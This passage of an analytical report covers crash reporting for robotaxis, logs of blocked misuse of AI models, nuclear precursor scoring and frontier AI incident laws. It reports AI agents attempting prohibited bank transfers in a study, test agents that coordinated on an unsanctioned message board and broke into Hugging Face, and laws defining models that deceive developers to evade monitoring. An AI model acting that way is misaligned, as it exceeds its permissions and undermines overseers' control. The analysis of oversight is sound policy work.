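Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were probably no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were at least twice as safe as human drivers would take 550 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the distance needed to show they were no worse than human drivers to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million.

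Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 51 million of them since March. At that pace, they would have passed RAND's figure in early July and reached roughly 350 million miles by early December.

Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, however. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was killed when another car hit him. The Waymo doesn't seem to have caused either death. But if reviewers leave out deaths that the robotaxi didn't cause, they should also leave out deaths that human drivers were involved in but didn't cause, which lowers the human death rate used for comparison. The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo because it includes rural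 roads and freeways.

### Why injuries can be settled before deaths

In 2013 Americans suffered about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, roughly 70 times the number of deaths. A study can therefore detect a difference in injuries after far fewer miles. Waymo's figures through June 2026 show how large the gap is:

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
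| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Deaths, at the national rate | About 3 | Too few to compare |

Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 1,024 injury crashes to 183. But if human drivers covered the same distance at the national death rate, they would have two deaths or fewer about 43 percent of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

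A 2024 analysis of 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and was the first study to reach statistical conclusions about more serious crashes. The peer-reviewed study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and none of its 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo. Kusano works for Waymo, but the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

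IIHS did its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough for a police report than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. To make the two sets of crashes comparable, researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, according to *Rise of the machines*. That judgment is partly subjective. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two further limits: robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt, and the study included no freeways, where human drivers have 22 percent of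 their police-reported crashes.

Waymo has a good answer to the concern about empty cars. Air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an air bag were also 82 percent less common.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. This doesn't contradict the injury figures, which cover only surface streets and so could not have shown the problem. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that reasoning from accident-free miles assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo has moved onto freeways and also updates its software, so its older miles are weaker evidence about the cars now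 on the road.

### What Cruise left out

All these comparisons assume that companies report fully. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

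Cruise staff met with regulators the next day and tried to show them a video. A bad internet connection apparently kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it, although many employees knew. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and errors of judgment, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators.

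California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A database would list this as one crash with a serious injury whether or not the company reported the dragging. If the company left it out, the crash would look like a human driver's fault that the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. But the dragging revealed a defect that every Cruise car shared. A company can therefore report every crash and still hide a hazard by leaving out part of what happened.

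The case also weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for dropping the one-day deadline, that most companies contact it promptly about noteworthy crashes anyway. Cruise did contact officials promptly. A longer deadline would not have helped either, because Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. NHTSA is right that verifying reports before submission would delay urgent information, but it could require companies to send the complete video soon after any crash with a serious injury.

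### Repealing a reporting rule hides the result

When Florida weakened its helmet law, officials kept counting motorcyclist deaths, so researchers could estimate the effect. If NHTSA's order expired in 2028, robotaxis would still crash, but companies would no longer have to report the crashes. The federal count could fall almost to zero, and someone looking only at the count might conclude that the order was never needed. West Germany's missing whooping cough reports were misleading in the same way.

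Repealing a preventive rule is risky but can show whether the rule was needed, whereas repealing a reporting rule removes the evidence needed to judge the repeal. The same would apply to incident reports under frontier AI laws. Repealing a crash reporting rule could even increase harm while reducing the number of reports, because investigators use the reports to find defects such as Avride's.

Some evidence would remain, because police would still record most deaths and insurers would still have claims. But police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, and an officer may not know what the software was doing.

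Narrowing a reporting rule causes a smaller version of the same problem. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Many such collisions probably do little damage, so raising the damage threshold can lower the number of reported crashes without making any car safer. A reviewer who compares 2024 with 2026 should use only crashes that companies had to report in both years, such as those in which an air bag deployed. NHTSA removed the zip code field from the reporting form in June 2025 and restored it in September, leaving a gap in data that researchers need to compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets.

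It is better to judge a reporting rule by whether anyone uses the reports. NHTSA says that reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations, which is a good reason to keep collecting them. It found duplicate reports nearly useless, so it makes sense to stop collecting those.

### When a good record should earn lighter rules

Robotaxi companies argue that a good safety record should entitle them to lighter rules. If their cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, a rule that delays the cars also causes injuries. Waymo cites a RAND study, which found that introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than humans would prevent more harm than waiting until they are much safer.

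The argument is strong for Waymo on city streets. Its record there has a comparison group and enough miles to settle the question of injuries, and an outside organization has reached a similar conclusion. This evidence would justify relaxing a preventive rule, such as a limit on the number of cars in a city where Waymo already operates. It doesn't justify lighter rules for Avride, whose mileage is not public, or for Waymo on freeways.

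A company's good safety record can also be partly due to the rules it wants removed. If a permit keeps robotaxis off difficult roads, their low crash rate doesn't show that they would be safe there. A regulator can test this by lifting one restriction at a time, in some places before others, and comparing crash rates. The federal government may be adding rules rather than lifting them, since Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that it is developing new requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road.

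The argument doesn't work for the reporting order itself, because the good record comes from the reports. Waymo takes its crash counts from its reports to NHTSA, and outsiders can trust them partly because NHTSA can fine the company for leaving a crash out. A company with a safe car therefore has good reason to want the order renewed in 2028.

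## Safeguards on AI models: counting blocked attempts as well as harm

Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and limit what a model can do on other computer systems. When a safeguard stops a harmful request, the only trace may be a line in the developer's own log, whereas a robotaxi crash leaves a damaged car and somebody outside the company usually knows about it. If the safeguards work, harm stays near zero whether thousands of people tried to misuse the model or nobody did.

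A count of completed harm also gives late warning. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful attempts. At ten attempts a month, about one gets through every eight years. If attempts rise to 100 a month, about one gets through every ten months. A reviewer would see the increase in the log of blocked attempts in the first month, but could miss it for most of a year by counting only completed harm.

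### Attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured attempted violations separately from completed ones. They built a simulated bank and asked two language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to transfer money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. The requests were not meant to trick the models, but most had a complication, such as vague wording or a claim of an emergency.

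Each request ran in three setups. In the first, the model could only write text. In the second, it had a payment tool, and the simulation recorded violations but let them go through. In the third, the simulation blocked every prohibited payment and recorded the attempt. With text alone, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules, and Mistral 7B did so in at most 18 percent of tests of any type. With the payment tool, the share of tests in which the models attempted or completed a prohibited transfer was often much higher:

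| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No complication | 63% | 0% |
| Vague wording | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

For the requests that needed arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82 percent of tests when the setup blocked everything, which meant none could be completed. It completed a violation in 41 percent of tests when the setup blocked nothing. Because these figures come from different setups, they don't support the paper's conclusion that blocking suppressed nearly half of the violations.

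The two figures may describe the same behavior. The design had 50 tests of each type in each setup, but the study reports 100 tests for this comparison, and some of its other results, such as 85 percent, would not be a whole number of tests out of 50. If the 100 tests combine both setups, 41 violations in each would produce exactly these figures. The total would be 82 violations, and the 41 in the setup without blocking would have gone through. Llama 3.1 would then have broken the rules in 82 percent of the tests in each setup.

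The study's main point holds despite this problem. Someone who counted only completed violations in the setup with blocking would have reported none, although the model kept trying to make prohibited payments.

The percentages are weak evidence about current models. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, the study covered a single task, and the researchers designed the requests to expose failures. A model that gets the arithmetic wrong can also exceed the limit by mistake, so an attempt doesn't prove intent. The simulation caught every prohibited payment, but a real safeguard may miss some.

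### What a model can do without its safeguards

Even when safeguards prevent harm, blocked attempts are evidence that the safeguards are needed. So are precursors, such as a harmful request that one filter misses and a second catches, or a weekend when a monitoring system fails but nobody happens to misuse the model. Developers can also switch the safeguards off in a controlled test and measure what the model can do.

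Misuse requires both a model that can help and a person who wants that help, so a reviewer needs to know what the model can do and whether people have tried to misuse it. Frequent requests for help making weapons are less alarming if the model can't provide anything useful. A capable model may also cause no harm for years if nobody dangerous has tried to use it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assesses a model's capabilities separately from the risk that remains after safeguards. It covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff first report on each model's capabilities. They test a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the model crosses a danger threshold, they write a second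 report on its safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. An internal group reviews both reports and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide whether to release the model.

The two reports serve the same purpose as a hospital model's separate predictions with and without treatment. A good safeguard lowers the remaining risk but not the measured capability.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, its safeguards were not the reason that no catastrophe had happened. OpenAI based its claim on capability tests rather than on the lack of incidents. It expected more dangerous models soon, and noted that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened.

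Capability tests have their own weaknesses. A model may perform worse in a test than in real use, and attackers may later find better ways to use it, so OpenAI treats a test result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The tests also don't show how many people would misuse the model. OpenAI decides for itself when a model warrants outside testing.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. This is a better reason to loosen a safeguard than a year with little harm, because if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the safeguard prevents less harm than it used to.

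### Stricter protections before Anthropic was sure it needed them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also tied its protections to capability, with each standard applying to models above a certain level of danger. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, May 2025) described the company's first use of the third standard, for a model called Claude Opus 4. The standard added protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and against theft of the model.

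Anthropic had not yet determined that Claude Opus 4 needed this standard, but gave two main reasons for applying it anyway. Its previous model had fallen short of the threshold, but it had already warned that later models might reach it. Using the protections early would also let its staff test and improve them before they became necessary. The policy allowed such caution and required the stricter standard for any model that Anthropic could not yet show to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower standard at the same time.

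The stricter protections used more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. This was a sound condition because it depended on what the model could do, not on whether anyone had caused a disaster with it.

But if the tests are never conclusive, the protections stay in place indefinitely, and some may be useless. That is easier to accept for narrow filters that most users never notice than for a rule that keeps a valuable model off the market.

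### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

Nuclear regulators have long had to judge safety with almost no accidents to count. In 1978 an expert committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyze events that could have led to an accident. The following year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage when its fuel overheated and partly melted. The NRC then set up a program to look for such events, called precursors, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

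Power plants must report certain faults and disturbances to the NRC. A contractor screens out about 85 percent of the reports, and analysts examine the rest using a computer model of the plant concerned. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations:

- If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that the event would have gone on to core damage, given the equipment that was working or broken at the time.
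- If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage for as long as it lasted.

A fault counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. The threshold for disturbances varies by plant but is never lower than that. A fault or disturbance that reaches one in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

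In October 2024, for example, a pressure relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) estimated that this raised the probability of core damage by three in a million. In 2002, inspections at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a corroded reactor vessel head and other faults, which the NRC estimated had raised the probability by six in 1,000. A count of accidents would include neither event, although the increase in risk was about 2,000 times as large at Davis-Besse.

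According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports, analysts studied 24 of the events, and nine were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported, so even a well-established reporting rule can miss serious events.

Over the decade to 2024, the NRC identified 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in the program's history. Two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Similarly, an AI company could block thousands of idle questions about explosives and one request from a trained chemist with a plan, and that request might matter more than all the others. A reviewer should therefore add up the probabilities of harm instead of counting the events.

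Precursor rates could stay flat even if oversight made no difference, as long as the plants were reliable, so the NRC goes too far when it takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that plant operators' risk management and its own oversight work. A possible problem with emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the outside supply fails, is also hard to see in the low total. Their failures caused 16 precursors in three years, tying the program's record.

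### What 200 blocked attempts are worth

The same method can turn a log of blocked attempts into an estimate of harm avoided. Suppose an AI developer blocks 200 attempts in a year to get help with a serious crime, and 1 percent of them would have succeeded without the safeguard:

200 × 0.01 = 2 harms avoided

This is an average, not a count of real victims. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one would have succeeded is about 87 percent. Both numbers depend on the accuracy of the log and the 1 percent figure, and the log needs several corrections.

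Some blocked attempts are false alarms. If 120 of the 200 came from novelists, students and security researchers, only 80 were genuine, and the estimate falls to 0.8. The reviewer should make this correction only if the 1 percent refers to genuine attempts. If that figure is already an average over everything the filter blocked, removing the false alarms would correct for them twice.

Repeat attempts are a bigger problem. Suppose ten people made the 80 genuine attempts, each trying eight times. Someone who gets an answer the first time doesn't need to ask again, so the safeguard caused the other 70 attempts. Counting each person once gives an estimate of 0.1 harms avoided. The estimate would stay near 0.8 only if every new try had its own 1 percent chance of success.

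Counting deterred attempts raises the estimate again. If another 40 people would have tried but didn't because they expected a refusal, the total is 50 people and 0.5 harms avoided. The log doesn't include these 40 people, but a developer could estimate their number by comparing attempts before and after it announces a safeguard, or by comparing attempts on its model with those on a similar model without one. The developer should exclude anyone who got the same help from another company's model.

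| What the reviewer knows | What counts | Harms avoided at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the log | 200 attempts | 2 |
| 120 attempts were false alarms | 80 attempts | 0.8 |
| Ten people made the other 80 | 10 people | 0.1 |
| The safeguard also deterred 40 people | 50 people | 0.5 |

The first estimate is 20 times the lowest, and all four use the same 1 percent. The 1 percent is the hardest part to justify. The NRC's analysts have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records of how often people whose requests were blocked would otherwise have committed the crime.

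For some kinds of harm, developers can partly measure what blocked attempts would have done. They can replay blocked payments in a simulated bank that lets them through, as Yu and colleagues did with their second setup. If none of 300 replays caused harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, by the same 3/*n* limit that applies to robotaxis. For weapons, a capability test can show whether the model would have given useful help, but someone still has to judge whether the user could have done the rest.

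The estimate can be useful even if it is rough. An expected rate of one harm every two years would justify an expensive safeguard if the harm is a deadly attack, but hardly any safeguard if it is a fraudulent $1,000 transfer.

The NRC's second calculation also applies here. Suppose a developer's monitoring fails completely for three days. If, without monitoring, ten people a year would make a serious attempt, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the failure adds about 0.0008 expected harms (10 × 0.01 × 3/365). Even if nobody tried anything during those days, leaving no blocked attempt or completed harm on file, the failure was still a precursor and belongs in the record.

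### Who does the counting

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate these figures. A company that wants credit for its safeguards can count every flagged message as an attack, while one that wants lighter rules can merge many attempts into a single case or make its filter less sensitive so that it flags fewer. Even an honest company may report twice as many blocked attempts after improving its filter, although the danger hasn't changed.

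The nuclear program has some protection against this. Plants must report events, and the NRC sets the thresholds and does the calculations. A second analyst checks each result, and the plant gets 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis before the NRC publishes it. In 1998 the commissioners insisted that the work remain independent of the staff who license reactors. The analysts also try not to count the same risk twice.

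AI developers mostly count blocked attempts themselves. Laws that require incident reports could set common definitions, but a reviewer also needs the number of separate accounts behind the attempts, a record of every change to the filter, and an outside check of a random sample of the log. Without that check, a reviewer can't tell how many of the blocked attempts were false alarms.

Anthropic has taken a step toward outside checks. In 2026 it began publishing risk reports, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as valuable but still largely reliant on self-reporting. In April, according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to request an external review of these reports.

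### GPT-2 and the argument from missing misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. One reason it gave for the full release was its finding that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far.

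This inference was better than it sounds, because the safeguard was partly gone by then. A version half the size of the full model had been public for about three months, and two young researchers had published their own copy of the full-size model in August. OpenAI's evidence therefore included months when outsiders had access to these versions. Releasing the model in stages had allowed something like a trial of each step before the next.

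The evidence was still limited because three months is a short time. OpenAI's own research had also found that people often considered GPT-2's text credible and that software could not always detect it, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed. And unlike Florida's change to its helmet law, the decision was irreversible, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

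GPT-2 did little known damage after its release, so OpenAI was probably right that the danger was small. That supports the decision about GPT-2 but is weak evidence about the dangers of more capable models, which need their own tests.

### Persuasion and election deepfakes

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

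OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not cite an absence of harm as its reason. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

The argument depends heavily on how OpenAI defines severe harm. An AI propaganda campaign that changed the result of a national election might kill nobody and cause no damage measurable in money. It would then fall outside the definition, however likely it was.

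OpenAI could have cited the lack of harm. Before the 2024 elections, many people predicted a flood of deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video of things people never said or did. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported afterward that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. They judged that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

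Some people did try to mislead voters. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Regulators later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

Safeguards might also have kept the number of deepfakes down. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. This count needs the same corrections as the log of 200. ChatGPT refused such images whether or not they were deceptive, so many of the requests were probably jokes, and one person could have made several.

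People whose requests ChatGPT blocked could use other image generators with fewer restrictions, yet damaging deepfakes were uncommon. OpenAI's safeguard was therefore probably not the main reason they were rare, which is stronger evidence that the danger from election deepfakes was modest in 2024. The evidence is weaker for private messages, which fact-checkers rarely see.

The record on deepfakes is even weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because a chatbot can try to change a voter's mind over a long conversation without using fake images. Later experiments found that such conversations can shift some people's political preferences by several points. The record would therefore have supported relaxing some rules on images, but not removing persuasion as a whole from the rules.

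### Framework changes that developers did not announce

Other changes to company safety frameworks have attracted less attention than the removal of persuasion. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account of what it changed. Zhu checked whether a reader of that account would learn about each change that affected what the developer had promised.

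For 64 percent of these changes, the account did not make clear what had changed. It mentioned the general subject of 34 percent, but not the particular change or its direction, and omitted the other 30 percent.

Zhu also found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to 48 percent, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. Developers seemed quieter about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, with 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings not clearly announced. But the difference almost disappears for changes missing entirely from the account, which were 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings.

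These figures depend on many judgments about what counts as a change or an announcement. AI models did much of the classification and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who reviewed the results. The individual examples are easier to verify. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one danger level partly by a substantial speedup in AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. A later version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement described the definitions as "sharpened."

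OpenAI's April 2025 list of changes did not mention a footnote that ordinarily exempts modified versions of less dangerous models from extra safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, criticized the company at the time for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given additional training). He welcomed the update overall but wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments."

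The companies whose announced changes Zhu quotes also gave reasons other than an absence of harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its protections fell behind, saying it wanted commitments that were achievable in the current environment. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Microsoft, citing regulatory obligations, began reviewing its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six.

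GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not follow, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If they did, competition could weaken safeguards even at companies that still take the danger seriously, and better records of blocked attempts would not prevent that.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether a lack of incidents contributed to the unannounced changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. They should also give the evidence behind each weakening, such as a capability test that found less danger than expected.

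## Frontier AI laws: incident reports, reviews and expiry dates

Incidents in 2026 made it hard to argue that AI rules were unnecessary because nothing had gone wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' systems during tests. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

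Demand for rules rose too. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, plan to make AI a top priority. But one academic interviewed for the article expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass.

The preparedness paradox in AI law is still mostly a prediction. California's law on frontier AI models has been in force only since January 2026, and no legislature has yet repealed such a law after several years without a serious incident. But if rules and safeguards work, such years will come, and the laws legislators write now will determine what evidence later reviewers have.

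### What incident counts can show

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used it to count 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

These numbers don't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, because the database doesn't measure how much AI is used. If incidents rise by 55 percent in a year while use doubles, incidents per use fall by more than a fifth. The count also depends on what journalists consider news. They may cover the first few voice-cloning frauds and ignore the thousandth, so the count can fall while the harm grows. The count doesn't reflect severity either, since the Hugging Face break-in and a single embarrassing chatbot reply might each get one entry.

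An incident database can show that a certain kind of failure is possible, however many cases go unreported. For example, one well-documented break-in refutes the claim that agents will stay inside a test. An empty database is weaker evidence that such failures don't happen, because a failure inside a company may have no outside victim to complain about it.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill for a national database of AI flaws, with common definitions and voluntary reporting. The definitions would help, but if reports fell by half, nobody could tell whether the models had improved or companies had stopped reporting.

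### What California requires companies to report

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, makes reporting compulsory. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

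1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
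4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

Only the fourth covers precursors to harm. If a foreign government copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical incident unless somebody was hurt.

The Hugging Face break-in may not qualify either. It apparently injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage, so it would have to count as deception. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' message board deceived OpenAI and whether a hacking test was designed to provoke such behavior.

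A developer must report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They may be the most useful evidence in the state's files, because a company has to describe the danger even if no one has been harmed. But both the summaries and the incident reports are confidential.

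The public will get a yearly report, starting in January 2027, with anonymized totals of the incidents the office has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' complaints. A reader who saw a total of two incidents would not know which safeguard failed or whether both happened at the same company. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, because companies don't have to confirm that they had no incidents. NHTSA created the same problem for robotaxis when it stopped requiring monthly confirmations.

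If the first report lists no critical incidents for 2026, that will be better evidence that the definition of "critical incident" is narrow than that the year was safe.

SB 53 also has a limited review clause. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," which all concern who has to obey the law. The law doesn't require anyone to review the definition of a critical safety incident or assess whether the law reduces danger, and it has no expiry date.

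The law requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the unannounced framework changes that Zhu found, but the law largely lets developers decide which changes are material.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft also required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them. A reviewer in 2030 will therefore have to rely mostly on what companies chose to report, unless another law requires outside audits by then.

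### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 counted events such as a critical failure of a model's controls as incidents if they showed a higher risk of serious harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the two states' transparency requirements substantially identical but notes that a New York agency has some power to write more detailed rules. That power matters because a company can satisfy California's law with very little. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with a minimal framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

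The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under its review clauses, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and must evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, not that officials had relaxed because nothing had happened. But the delay also shortens the record available to the Commission for its evaluation. If the 2029 deadline stands, the rules will have applied for 20 months at most.

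The leading proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Its definition of an incident is close to California's but removes the requirement of death or injury from two categories, so any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would count. The loss-of-control category probably includes the Hugging Face break-in. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safeguards continuously, with access to unredacted records.

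The bill would require a Commerce Department official to review, at least every two years, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which models and companies it covers. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models start to exceed 10²⁶ operations. But as training methods improve, developers can build a dangerous model with less computing power, and the official could not then extend the law to cover it.

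The FRONTIER Act would also replace the state laws most similar to it. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names those of California, New York and Illinois. Switching to the federal definition would probably raise the number of reported incidents that year, even if the models behaved as before. A later reviewer should compare only incidents that both definitions cover, as with crash reports from before and after NHTSA changed its reporting threshold.

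The FRONTIER Act is not close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill in committee, and Saxena reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January have to start again.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for a stricter law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on the choices of developers and governments, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. If so, a safe record under careful developers doesn't show that careless ones would have been safe.

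The five principles, as Stanton describes them, are:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access."
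- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.
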